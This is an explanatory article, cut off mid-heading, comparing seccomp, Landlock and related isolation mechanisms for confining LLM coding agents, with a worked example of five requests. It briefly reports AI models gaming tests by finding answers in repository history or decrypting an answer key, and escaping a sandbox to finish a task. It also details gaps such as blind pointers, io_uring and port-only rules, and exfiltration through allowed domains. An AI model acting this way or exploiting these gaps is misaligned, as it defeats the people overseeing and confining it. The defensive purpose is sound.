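# Operating system isolation for LLM agents: seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt, user namespaces and gVisor compared

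## What is a sandbox for an agent meant to stop?

A sandbox is a confined environment for a program that its user doesn't fully trust. Phones run apps in sandboxes, browsers do much the same with web pages, and software companies have more recently begun to sandbox large language model (LLM) agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next action. Sandboxes matter most when the tools include a shell, the text interface through which a user can start any program on the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a shell and run on developers' own laptops.

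Nearly all the mechanisms used to sandbox LLM agents are older than the agents. Linux has seccomp, which filters the requests a program makes to the operating system, Landlock, which sets rules for files and network ports, and user namespaces, which give a program a private view of accounts and other resources. macOS has Seatbelt. gVisor is separate software that places a second operating system core between a program and the real one. Engineers call these mechanisms isolation primitives. A sandbox combines one or more of them with a policy, which sets out what the program inside may do. Its purpose is to protect the host, meaning the computer and its files, accounts and operating system.

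### Why an agent's command has all its user's rights

The kernel is the core of an operating system, with full access to memory, disks and every other device. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook, defines a process as the execution of a program with restricted rights. A process needs the kernel's permission to access another process's memory, read or write the disk, or change a hardware setting. The processor enforces these limits using a single bit that records whether it is in user mode, where it blocks dangerous instructions, or in kernel mode, where it runs any instruction.

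A program that wants to open a file must ask the kernel through a system call. The textbook chapter *Mechanism* by Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) describes the steps. The program puts the call's number and arguments, such as a file name, in agreed places, then executes a trap instruction. The trap switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address the kernel set when the machine started, so the program can't choose which kernel code runs. The kernel looks up the number, checks the arguments, does the work if the rules permit it, and returns control in user mode. If processes could bypass this and send commands straight to the disk, any of them could read or overwrite all of it, regardless of file permissions. Early Unix had around twenty system calls, and most operating systems now have a few hundred. An agent uses them for everything it does to the host's files or network.

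The kernel's access rules depend mostly on the user account. Every Linux process carries ID numbers for the user it belongs to, and the kernel compares them with a file's owner and permissions. According to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs. Starting a new program normally leaves those IDs unchanged, apart from a few specially marked programs. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent may start a shell, which starts a package installer, which runs a script written by a stranger. Every process in this chain has the developer's ID, and the kernel doesn't record whether a language model chose an action, so the script can open any file that the developer can open.

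*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term ambient authority for credentials and permissions that are automatically available where the agent runs. On a laptop, these include login files for cloud services, access tokens in the shell's settings, and access to the developer's documents and source code. Pirch and colleagues argue for treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, someone whose mistakes the system must survive and who may have been deceived by an attacker. Without a sandbox, the kernel instead gives the agent the same access as the owner of the home directory.

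The textbook remedy is the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the privileges it needs for its job. Separate user accounts apply the principle to people, so they help little on a machine with one user. A sandbox applies it to a single program or even a single command.

### Who or what causes the harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering article on its own agents, distinguishes three sources of risk. None of them quite fits the usual picture of a malicious program, in which an attacker writes the harmful code in advance, a scanner can look for it in the file, and the user would never knowingly run it.

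In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The user may want to get past an annoying check, or may run a destructive command that they don't understand. The user is authorised to use the account, and the program that does the damage may be a standard system tool. A sandbox helps against carelessness but much less against a determined user, who has other ways to run the same command. For example, Anthropic lets administrators force the Claude Code sandbox on for a whole organisation, but developers keep their usual access in any terminal outside Claude Code, according to its documentation.

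Model misbehaviour means that the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for, with no malicious author involved. The model writes its commands as it goes and may write different ones next time, so there is no fixed code to inspect beforehand. Better models don't necessarily reduce the risk. They misread fewer situations and make fewer obvious errors than weaker models but, in Anthropic's experience, are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had written down. One Claude model searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Another worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

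External attackers are the most familiar threat, and some of their methods are conventional, such as attacking the software around the model. Prompt injection is new. An attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they were its task. The attacker doesn't have to get a program onto the machine. A paragraph in a project's README file may be enough, because the developer's own agent acts on it with the developer's rights.

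Much of a sandbox's appeal is that it works the same way whether the user, the model or an attacker causes the harm. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it. The other defences depend on a person or a model judging well at the right moment. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky action. Anthropic's telemetry showed that they approved about 93% of the prompts and gave each one less attention as the number grew. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users were negligent, but it does suggest that a rare bad request will reach a person who is in the habit of clicking yes. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex users on Windows once had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read, or grant full access. A second model can do the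 approving instead, but Anthropic's reviewer model lets through roughly 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

### Two measures

One way to judge a sandbox is by what it leaves exposed. Manadhata and Wing, in *An Attack Surface Metric*, define a system's attack surface as the resources an attacker can use to attack it: methods to call, channels to connect to, and data to send or receive. The more of these an attacker has, the less secure the system is. A resource counts for more if an attacker could do greater damage through it, and for less if getting access to it takes more effort.

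The attacker is inside the sandbox, so the attack surface is the outside code that the confined program can still reach, where a flaw could undo the confinement. This includes the kernel code behind every system call the policy permits, and any helper process or network relay that handles the program's requests. Under seccomp, Landlock or user namespaces, the program still makes its calls to the host's kernel (known as a shared kernel), so flaws in that kernel remain a concern even when the policy is strict.

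Attack surface is only a proxy for security. Manadhata and Wing compared two file-transfer servers and found, as they had expected, more published vulnerability reports for the one with the larger attack surface. A comparison of two servers is weak evidence, but the reasoning behind the measure is hard to fault, since a program can't exploit code it can't reach.

The other measure is permission granularity, or how finely a mechanism can separate what is allowed from what isn't. IronClaw, a security-first agent, has four permissions for its sandboxed tools, a system Pirch and colleagues call coarse-grained. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that is near the fine end and can distinguish web requests by host, path and method (whether the request fetches or sends something, for instance). If a mechanism is too coarse for the job, the person writing the policy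 has to either grant too much access or block actions the job requires.

Finer permissions can increase the attack surface. To apply its rules for web requests, for example, Sandlock sends the traffic through a relay outside the sandbox that reads each request before passing it on. The confined program can reach this relay, so the relay's code is additional attack surface. Whether the finer control is worth the added attack surface depends on which distinctions the task needs.

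### One repair job, five requests

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a code repository on a laptop. The agent reads the test and runs it, and the error message shows that a library is missing. It edits a source file, installs the library from a package registry (a public server for reusable code) and runs the test again. These are routine steps. Wang and Zheng describe agents that start tools for such work dozens of times a minute, on machines where SSH keys are stored beside the source code. An SSH key is a file that lets its owner log in to other computers, often including the servers that hold the team's code.

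Somewhere in this work, for any of Anthropic's three reasons, the agent's commands could make the following requests.

| No. | Request | Good policy | What the mechanism has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a file in the project | Allow | The project folder and the rest of the disk |
| 2 | Read the user's SSH key | Refuse | Files that belong to the same user |
| 3 | Fetch a package from an approved registry | Allow | The registry and other hosts |
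| 4 | Send data to an unknown host on port 443 | Refuse | Two hosts on the same port |
| 5 | Send data to an approved host, but into a stranger's account | Refuse | Two accounts at the same host |

Without a sandbox, all five requests succeed, because the developer owns the project and the key, and an ordinary account may open outgoing connections. The requests get harder to separate further down the table. A rule about folders can settle the first two. Port numbers can't distinguish request 3 from request 4, because the registry also uses 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, so the mechanism has to distinguish hosts. Request 5 goes to the right host and differs only in whose account receives the data, and that information is inside the encrypted connection.

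The defaults of real products show how hard it is to get all five requests right. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers shell commands, while the built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. Once on, the sandbox allows request 1. By default it also allows request 2, because commands can read almost the entire computer. Anthropic says this includes credential files unless the user lists them for protection. For requests 3 and 4, Claude Code normally asks the developer the first time a command needs a new domain, so refusing request 4 depends on the same attention that faded with the earlier prompts. A stricter setting refuses unlisted hosts outright. Request 5 goes through once the host is on the list, because the relay that checks connections looks at the host's name and by default doesn't inspect the encrypted contents.

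Codex takes the opposite approach. OpenAI ships it with network access off and a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project. These defaults stop requests 4 and 5, but they also stop request 3, which this repair needs to finish. According to OpenAI, the agent in on-request mode then asks for permission to go beyond these limits, so a reviewer has to decide again.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Request 2 does most of its damage when request 4 or 5 follows, since a stolen key is of no use to an attacker until it leaves the machine. A program with unrestricted access to the disk could tamper with the system and gain the network access that the sandbox denied it, which is why Anthropic insists on both limits. The goal is much older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* called it confinement, which means letting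 a borrowed program have access to data while making sure that it can't release the information.

Even the clearest refusal in the table depends on the task. An agent doesn't need the SSH key to repair a test, but it may need it if the developer adds "and push the fix to the team's server", because git often logs in with that key. Anthropic lists hiding the key file as one reason such a push fails.

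### Three assumptions

Designers built the isolation primitives for ordinary programs, and in using them people tend to assume three things that hold less securely for agents.

The first assumption is that somebody knows a program's needs in advance. Phone apps declare their permissions before they run, and a web server's operator can list the files and ports it uses. But nobody knows whether an agent's repair will need a new package until the agent has read the error message. Wang and Zheng describe agent behaviour as "generated, not known in advance". Their example is an installation step that needs the network and permission to write library files, followed by a test run that should have neither. A single fixed policy for both steps will either break the installation or leave the test run with more rights than it needs.

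Permitted actions can still do harm, as Request 5 shows. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that files could leave one of its products through the company's own address, which was on the list of allowed destinations. Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to the list grants access to every function reachable there, including functions that nobody had in mind when approving it.

The last assumption is that getting past the boundary is rare and difficult. Sandbox designers accept that kernels have flaws because finding and exploiting one has taken skill and time, and most programs never try. Wang and Zheng build this assumption into their design by trusting the host's kernel and leaving its vulnerabilities out of scope. However, an agent that meets an obstacle may look for ways around it as part of its work, and each further attempt takes only some computing time. The evidence so far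 is mixed. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, but it also reports that seccomp, gVisor and the software that runs its virtual machines have been dependable, and that the component that failed was a network relay it had built itself.

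## What can seccomp block, and what can it not see?

Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a Linux kernel feature that limits which system calls a process may make. It checks each call as it enters the kernel, before the kernel has looked up any file, owner or network address. Checking this early makes seccomp robust and keeps its overhead low, but it also makes its control coarse.

### From four calls to a programmable filter

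Andrea Arcangeli, a kernel developer, wrote seccomp for CPUShare, a side project that was going to let owners of Linux machines sell idle processor time to strangers. The owners needed some assurance that the strangers' code couldn't touch anything else. *Securely renting out your CPU with Linux*, a news article from January 2005, describes seccomp as a one-way switch. After turning it on, a process could read and write through channels it already had open, return from a signal (an interruption sent by the kernel) and exit. The kernel killed the process if it tried anything else. Critics pointed out that ptrace, an existing debugging interface, could do the same job with a small change, but Arcangeli wanted something short enough for others to verify. In his note on the patch, he promised to remove seccomp if CPUShare failed and nobody else had started using it.

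CPUShare never took off. When a security hole turned up in seccomp in early 2009, Linus Torvalds wondered whether anyone used it. *Seccomp and sandboxing* (Corbet, 2009) reports that probably nobody did, but that Google wanted it for plugins in Chrome. Chrome's developers liked how easy seccomp was to check, but its four permitted calls were too few for browser code. A plugin had to send nearly every other request to a monitor process, which was slow and awkward. Adam Langley of Google posted a version that took a list of permitted calls. Other developers also wanted rules about the calls' arguments, and James Morris complained that another security scheme was taking shape "without a well-formed threat model".

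The version that Linux adopted came from Will Drewry, who worked on Chromium. In the patch *[RFC,PATCH 0/2] dynamic seccomp policies (using BPF filters)*, Drewry (2012) gave its goal as "reducing the kernel attack surface", which is narrower than confining a program. Linux 3.5 brought the filters to ordinary PC processors the same year. Chrome, Firefox, the OpenSSH login server and Docker all use them now, according to *Seccomp*, a set of course notes (Kerrisk, 2025). Docker runs its containers under a filter by default (Hill-Daniel, 2026, *[PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*), so an agent in a Docker container normally runs under one even if its developers didn't set it up.

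### One call, step by step

A filter is a small program written for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple virtual machine inside the kernel. BPF dates from 1992 and was first used to select network packets for a monitoring tool. Filtering system calls is similar, because both tasks involve testing a few numbers and branching on the result. A filter has at most 4,096 instructions and can only jump forwards, so it can't loop and always finishes. It also keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it can't allow a program's first connection and refuse its second.

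Suppose the agent from the repair job runs a command that opens a file with the openat system call. The kernel runs the filter before acting on the call. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. A well-written filter checks the architecture first, since the same number can refer to different calls under different calling conventions.

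The filter returns an action for each system call. "Allow" lets the kernel carry out the call as usual. "Error" makes the kernel skip the call and return an error code that the filter's author chose, and "kill" ends the process immediately. "Notify" suspends the call and passes it to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. A few other actions support logging and debugging.

Seccomp can respond to a forbidden call by returning an error or killing the process. Killing a browser process makes sense, because one that makes a forbidden call is probably under an attacker's control, but the choice is less clear for an agent. If an agent's command fails with an error, the model receives the message as text and can try a permitted approach instead. The risk is that it might also look for a way around the restriction.

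Kerrisk gives an example of a filter that checks a system call's arguments, in this case the flags in a request to open a file. It allows reading, returns an error for writing and kills a process that asks to create a file. A test on one file confirmed all three results. The filter would have treated any other file the same way.

### Rules that child processes inherit

If a process's filters let it start children, the children inherit those filters and keep them when they load a different program. Nobody can remove a filter once it is installed. A process can add more if its existing filters still allow that. The kernel then runs all of them and applies the highest-ranking result. Kill outranks error, error outranks notify, and allow ranks last, so an added filter can remove permissions but can't restore them.

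Filter inheritance suits agents rather well. When an agent's shell starts a package installer that runs a third-party script, every process in that chain runs under the filter that the sandbox put on the first one, even if the sandbox's author didn't know the script existed.

Filter inheritance also creates a danger, which the no_new_privs flag removes. Some Unix programs, such as sudo, carry a mark that makes them run with their owner's rights, usually the administrator's, no matter who starts them. Such a program may later make a call to give up those rights. If an ordinary user could put a filter on it, the filter could make that call appear to succeed without the kernel carrying it out, and the program would keep running with full rights. The kernel therefore accepts filters from an ordinary process only if the process or an ancestor has set no_new_privs. Once the flag is set, the kernel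 ignores the marks, and the flag can't be unset. Processes that already hold administrator rights in their own namespace can install filters without it. An agent in a sandbox that sets this flag can't use sudo to gain administrator rights, even if its user can, which is a useful restriction on a developer's laptop.

### A file name that the filter can't read

Some system calls can be filtered on their raw numbers alone. The call that creates a network socket, for example, takes the type of network as a plain number. A file name is too long for one of these numbers, so the program passes a pointer, the address in its own memory where the name begins. The filter receives the address but cannot read what is stored there. A request to read the user's SSH key and a request to read the failing test both reach the filter as openat plus an address, possibly the same address if the program reuses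 the memory.

Kernel developers deliberately prevented seccomp filters from following pointers. Programs often run several threads, which are separate strands of execution that share memory. If a filter could follow pointers, it could read the file name in one thread's request and approve it. Another thread could then replace the name before the kernel read it again to open the file, so the kernel would open a file that the filter never approved. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and it was common in earlier systems that intercepted calls. The kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, counts the ban on following pointers among seccomp's advantages, because a filter that tests only the numbers passed in a call avoids this race.

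That safety restriction now hides more from filters, because newer calls such as openat2 and clone3 put even their option flags in a structure behind a pointer, so that kernel developers can add options later. With openat2, Kerrisk's filter couldn't distinguish reading from writing. *Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) described a plan by the kernel developer Kees Cook to copy such a structure once and have both the filter and the call use the copy. The plan would not have followed pointers inside the structure, because Torvalds had no patience for them, and it would have left file names unreadable. Cook also hoped to avoid eBPF, BPF's more capable successor, which would have given filters more kernel code to interact with. He wanted "absolutely zero surprises" from seccomp, and was willing to give up finer permissions to keep the attack surface small.

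Edge thought the feature might arrive before the end of 2020. The abstract of a 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, still proposed something like it, and reported that system tools had trouble using openat2's features under containers' default filters. In the slides, *seccomp and pointers*, the sketch of such a filter is labelled "very hand-wavy". According to the kernel documentation, seccomp filters still cannot follow pointers.

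Edge also reported that a seccomp filter can't examine individual requests made through io_uring, an interface Linux has had since 2019. A program using io_uring places batches of requests in memory it shares with the kernel, and these can include opening files and making connections. The filter can only refuse io_uring as a whole. A policy meant to block network access has to cover this route as well.

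### Passing the decision to a supervisor

Since Linux 5.0, released in 2019, a filter has been able to pass chosen system calls to a supervisor process that can read file names. According to the manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, when the filter returns "notify", the kernel suspends the calling thread and sends the supervisor the call's number, its arguments and the thread's ID. With suitable rights, the supervisor can read the file name from that thread's memory. It can then perform the action itself and return a result, or return an error. Since Linux 5.5, it can also tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

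Seccomp's user notification feature was meant for container managers. If a program in a container asked to mount a disk but lacked permission, the more privileged manager would mount it on the program's behalf. Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor can also open a file and add it to the confined program's file descriptor table.

An agent's sandbox cannot safely rely on a supervisor that pauses every openat, reads the file name, refuses the SSH key and lets other calls continue. The manual page states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Cook and another kernel developer, Christian Brauner, helped to write that warning, as the change record by Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk, *seccomp_unotify.2*, shows. Their reason is the race that the pointer ban was supposed to prevent. When the supervisor lets a call continue, the kernel reads the file name from the program's memory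 again, and another thread may have changed it while the supervisor was deciding.

The kernel documentation advises a supervisor to copy the arguments into its own memory before deciding, which "allows for an atomic decision". The call that follows is equally safe only if the supervisor carries it out using the copy, because a call that continues in the confined program reads from the original memory, which the program may have changed.

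So "continue" is acceptable only where some other mechanism would stop a bad call anyway. The supervisor can safely refuse a call, or carry it out itself using a private copy of the arguments, as Wang and Zheng's Sandlock does for network connections. Carrying out calls makes the supervisor more complicated, and it means using the supervisor's own rights on the basis of data from an untrusted program. If that program dies in the middle of a request, Linux may give its thread ID to another process, and a supervisor that doesn't check for this could read the wrong process's memory. If the supervisor dies, later calls of the chosen types fail with an error instead of going through.

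In May 2026 Cong Wang, Sandlock's first author, asked kernel developers to close the race. Wang (2026) argued in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp* that supervisors without administrator rights can't safely allow a call based on the data a pointer refers to, and so "can only deny or unconditionally allow". This overstates the problem a little, because a supervisor can open a file itself and hand it over. The claim is fair for a call that starts a new program, since one process can't make that call for another. Under Wang's patch, the kernel would have kept the arguments the supervisor had checked and used them when the call resumed. A reviewer objected that this spread seccomp-specific logic all over the kernel.

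Wang's second attempt, *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, would let the supervisor describe a substitute call, with its data already in kernel memory, for the kernel to perform instead. It covered opening a file, attaching a socket to an address, and writing. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, worried that decent coverage might need many new entry points that nothing else would use. He also objected to Wang's description of the threat as "adversarial AI agents", and suggested that Wang meant several tasks that all run untrusted code and may share memory. Wang agreed to change the wording. Lutomirski seems right, because the race depends on a program altering its memory at the right moment, regardless of whether a language model or a person wrote the program. The kernel documentation describes neither version of the fix.

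### What a filter is worth to an agent's sandbox

Linux has roughly 400 system calls, by Kerrisk's count, and most programs use only a small fraction of them. A seccomp filter can block the rest, which also keeps the program from reaching any kernel code accessible only through those calls. For the computational jobs Arcangeli had in mind, seccomp could block nearly all system calls.

An agent's shell benefits much less, because it may start a compiler, a version control tool, a package manager and a test runner, and the filter has to permit every call they need. The manual strongly recommends listing the permitted calls, because a list of forbidden ones goes out of date each time Linux gains a dangerous call. But whoever writes the list has to know which calls each program needs, and these can change even for a familiar program. Version 2.26 of the GNU C library, which most Linux programs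 use to make their calls, switched from open to openat for opening files. A filter that is too strict may also break a rarely used part of a program, which testing is unlikely to reveal. Sandlock instead forbids a limited set of calls that its other layers don't cover, which keeps developers' tools working but leaves more of the kernel exposed. Even a short list of permitted calls can expose a lot of the kernel, since openat alone leads to a great deal of file-system code.

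The five test requests show how finely a filter can draw permissions.

| Request | What the filter receives | The choice it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a project file | openat, a pointer, flags for writing | Writing to any file, or to none |
| 2. Read the SSH key | openat, a pointer, flags for reading | Reading any file, or none |
| 3. Fetch a package | A request for an internet socket, then connect with a pointer to the destination | All internet connections, or none |
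| 4. Send data to an unknown host | The same as for request 3 | The same |
| 5. Send data to a stranger's account | The same as for request 3 | The same |

The flags show only that request 1 is a write and request 2 is a read. This doesn't help, because the agent has to read the test and the source code, and the filter can't distinguish those files from the key.

Seccomp is better suited to restricting networking, because the type of network is a number that a filter can check. A short rule can refuse internet sockets while permitting Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Requests 3, 4 and 5 then fail, provided the filter also blocks io_uring and the program doesn't inherit an open connection.

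The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends other mechanisms for rules about files and the flow of information. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex divides the work this way on Linux, enforcing its limits on file writes with Landlock and its default ban on network access with seccomp. The network ban is an all-or-nothing rule, which is the kind seccomp enforces best.

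Claude Code can't shut off networking so completely, because its commands need to reach approved sites through a relay. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says the Linux version is based on bubblewrap, a tool that builds sandboxes out of Linux namespaces, and doesn't mention seccomp. The sandbox does block Unix sockets, which a seccomp filter can do. Anthropic warns that these sockets can give access to powerful services outside the sandbox. Access to Docker's socket, for example, amounts to access to the host. The block also prevents sandboxed commands from starting Windows programs when Linux runs inside Windows, because Linux passes those requests to Windows over a Unix socket.

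## What can Landlock forbid that seccomp cannot?

A seccomp filter cannot let an agent open the failing test while blocking the SSH key, because it runs before the kernel has looked up either file. Landlock checks the request after the kernel has identified the file, so it can allow one and block the other. It is a Linux Security Module, a part of the kernel that can block actions on files, sockets and other processes. Older modules, such as AppArmor, mostly enforce a policy that an administrator sets for the whole machine. With Landlock, any process can restrict itself without administrator rights, which helps a developer who wants to confine an agent on a company laptop.

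Landlock was added to the kernel in 2021 with Linux 5.13, according to Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7*. Its design document, *landlock.rst*, allows for the possibility that the process setting the rules is compromised or contains a back door, so Landlock has to be safe for the rest of the system whoever uses it. A ruleset can only add to existing restrictions and never overrides a file's ordinary permissions.

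### Declare, permit, enforce

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a program first creates a ruleset and lists the rights it handles, such as reading files, deleting them or connecting to a network port. The kernel will refuse every action on the list unless a rule permits it, and will leave other actions alone. The exception is moving a file to another directory, which every ruleset forbids by default. The list keeps a system update from breaking the program, because a newer kernel may be able to restrict more actions but won't restrict any that the program's author didn't list and test.

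The program then adds rules, which can grant access but not take it away. A file rule grants rights over a single file, or over a directory and everything beneath it. The program identifies the directory by opening it and passing the kernel the resulting file descriptor, a handle to the directory itself. A network rule grants the right to connect to a port or listen on one.

An ordinary process must set the no_new_privs flag before it can enforce the ruleset, as it must before installing a seccomp filter. The rules then apply to the process and every process it starts later, and nobody can remove them. A forbidden action fails with an error.

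An agent's software would typically start a child process, restrict it and then load the shell in it. The shell can still use files that were opened before the restriction, so the software has to close any it doesn't want to pass on. A ruleset used to apply only to the thread that enforced it and to that thread's descendants, but Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, added an option that covers all of a process's threads at once.

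### A rule about a place

When a command asks to open a file, the kernel resolves the path to a particular file, and Landlock then checks for rules on that file and the directories above it. Another thread can still change the path in the program's memory, but this doesn't affect the check because the kernel has already found the file. This avoids the race that keeps seccomp filters from following pointers, which is why Wang and Zheng use Landlock for Sandlock's path rules. Landlock also checks files opened through io_uring, whereas a seccomp filter can only block io_uring entirely.

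Landlock's rules depend on where a file is, so if a command could move the SSH key into the project folder, the key would fall under the project's more generous rule. Landlock's first version prevented this by permitting renames and links only within a single directory, which is inconvenient for development tools. Since the second version, a ruleset can allow moves between directories, but the kernel refuses any move that would give the agent more access to the file than it had before. The agent can then reorganise the project's files but cannot move the key into the project folder.

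Docker commonly uses OverlayFS, which lays one directory over another and presents a merged view. Landlock treats the merged view as a separate set of files, so a rule on an underlying directory has no effect there. Anyone confining an agent inside a container therefore has to write rules for the merged view that the agent sees.

### Adding layers

A process that already has a ruleset can add another. The kernel permits an action only if every ruleset and the usual file permissions allow it. For example, an agent's shell could start a test run with a second ruleset that removes network access, and the test run couldn't regain that access by adding a third.

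Within a layer, by contrast, one rule that grants access is enough, whether it is on the file or on any directory above it. A developer therefore can't grant read access to the home directory and then make an exception for the folder with the SSH key. Salaün recommends granting access to narrow directories, such as one documents folder for reading and one temporary folder for writing, instead of read access to the whole home directory. This is safer, but somebody has to list the directories. Many developers keep compilers, package caches and settings in the home directory, and some of the settings files contain access tokens.

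The kernel accepts at most 16 layers of stacked Landlock rulesets. Salaün advises shells and container managers to build their rulesets carefully, because the programs they start may want to add their own.

Layers also make it hard to give an agent more access later. If the agent needs another directory, its software has to start a new process with a different ruleset, because the running process can't gain rights. *[RFC] Landlock*, a proposal from February 2026, would let a supervisor change a running program's restrictions. The kernel documentation of June 2026 still describes enforcement as irreversible.

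### From files to UDP

Programs find out what Landlock can restrict by checking the kernel's Landlock ABI version. The ABI (application binary interface) defines how programs call the kernel.

| ABI version | Linux version | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Rules for reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Rules for TCP ports |
| 6 | 6.12 | Limits on signals and abstract Unix sockets |
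| 7 | 6.15 | Control over the logging of refused requests |
| 8 | 7.0 | Enforcement on all threads of a process |
| 9 | 7.1 | Rules for Unix sockets that have a file name |
| 10 | 7.2 | Rules for UDP ports |

Versions 2, 3 and 5 dealt with moving files, truncating them (cutting them short or emptying them) and sending commands to devices.

Landlock had no network rules at first. Salaün (2023), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock updates for v6.7*, introduced rules written by Konstantin Meskhidze for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. For more than two years, a ruleset that forbade every TCP connection still left UDP open, which sends separate packets without setting up a connection, so the ruleset couldn't by itself stop data from leaving the machine. Phoronix mentioned complications with covering UDP.

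Linux 7.2 closed that gap in 2026 with two rights, described in Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*. One covers the local port, and the other covers connecting to a remote port or sending a packet directly to it. Even looking up a host's address can need several rules, because a program may contact port 53 over UDP or TCP, and for UDP it also needs permission to use whatever local port the kernel picks.

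Landlock's network rules do not cover some protocols. The TCP rules used to apply by accident to SCTP and a few other protocols, but Mikhail Ivanov fixed that error, and those protocols are now deliberately exempt. Wang and Zheng note that ICMP, which ping uses, is also not covered. A sandbox meant to cut off the network entirely still needs seccomp or another mechanism to refuse sockets for these protocols.

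The rules for local communication may matter as much to an agent's user. Since version 6, a ruleset can stop a command from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox, so the command can't shut down the developer's editor. It can also block abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file, that outside processes created. Neither limit allows exceptions. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, extended control to sockets with a file name, such as Docker's. A seccomp filter can refuse all Unix sockets or none, but Landlock can now refuse Docker's socket and still permit one that a test creates in the project folder.

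Landlock's default logging was built for ordinary programs and suits agents badly. In *Landlock news #5*, Salaün (2025) urged developers to try their sandboxed programs on Linux 6.15 and review the log. By default, the kernel logs a refusal only if the request came from the program that enforced the ruleset. It doesn't log refusals for programs loaded afterwards, because a program's author knows how that program behaves but may not know about others. Every command in an agent's shell is one of those other programs. Unless the agent's software switches on the additional logging, the log won't show a refused attempt to read the SSH key, which the user would want to know about. In Linux 7.2, a ruleset can mute expected refusals for particular files or ports, which makes the fuller log easier to use.

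*[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (Salaün, 2026) added several fixes and tracepoints, which let monitoring tools follow Landlock's decisions. The possible rules stayed the same. An August 2026 edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page still lists two types of rule, one for file hierarchies and one for TCP or UDP ports.

### A ruleset for the repair job

For the agent that is repairing a failing test, a sensible ruleset on Linux 7.2 would handle all the file and network rights and both limits on local communication. Its rules would permit the following:

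- reading and running programs in the system directories, and reading the system's settings;
- reading, writing, creating, deleting, moving and running files in the project folder and a temporary folder;
- connecting to TCP port 443, and looking up host names through port 53.

The home directory gets no rule, apart from any toolchain or package cache that the repair needs.

The agent can write its source file (request 1), because the project folder has a rule that permits writing. It can't read the SSH key (request 2), since neither the key nor any directory above it has a rule that permits reading. Landlock makes this distinction without a supervisor.

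Landlock's network rules specify a port but not a host. Fetching a package from the approved registry (request 3) and sending data to an unknown host (request 4) both mean connecting to port 443, so a rule that allows that port permits both. It also permits sending data to a stranger's account at an approved host (request 5). Without the rule, all three requests fail, and the agent can't install the missing library.

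A relay on the laptop can check host names, but the sandbox needs something besides Landlock to make the relay the only way out. A Landlock ruleset that permits only the relay's port also permits that port number on every other machine, so the agent could still reach an unknown host that listens there.

### What Landlock leaves open

The Linux 7.0 edition of Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) lists nine families of system calls whose effects on files Landlock can't yet restrict. They include the calls for changing the current directory, reading a file's details, locking it, and changing its permissions, owner, timestamps or extended attributes. In the repair job, a command could find out that the SSH key exists, how large it is and when it last changed. It could also change the key's permissions, since the developer owns the file. None of this reveals the key, but it does leave the command some access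 to the home directory.

A process under Landlock file restrictions also can't mount or rearrange file systems, so tools that build containers may fail inside the sandbox.

Landlock reduces the kernel's attack surface much less than seccomp does. It checks requests deeper inside the kernel, so a refused request to open a file has already run the code that looks up the file's name. Landlock doesn't restrict system calls unrelated to files, ports, signals or sockets. If a flaw in one of those calls gives a program control of the kernel, the program can also bypass Landlock, which is part of the same kernel.

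Nobody knows how many such flaws remain, but the rate of fixes gives some idea. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) wrote that AI was behind so many of that week's fixes that he would stop mentioning it. He relayed a claim that, for BPF at least, fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, and he thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. Many of these bugs probably don't affect security, but a shared kernel with a growing backlog of known bugs is still a good reason to pair Landlock with a strict seccomp filter.

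Landlock also adds code to the kernel. According to the Landlock project's site, support for the audit log alone increased Landlock's kernel code by 46%. In Salaün's test reports, the code grew by a third within a year, from 1,933 lines before the changes for Linux 7.0 to 2,571 after those for 7.3. That is still little code for the distinctions Landlock makes, and Salaün's tests exercise about 92% of it.

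### When the kernel is too old

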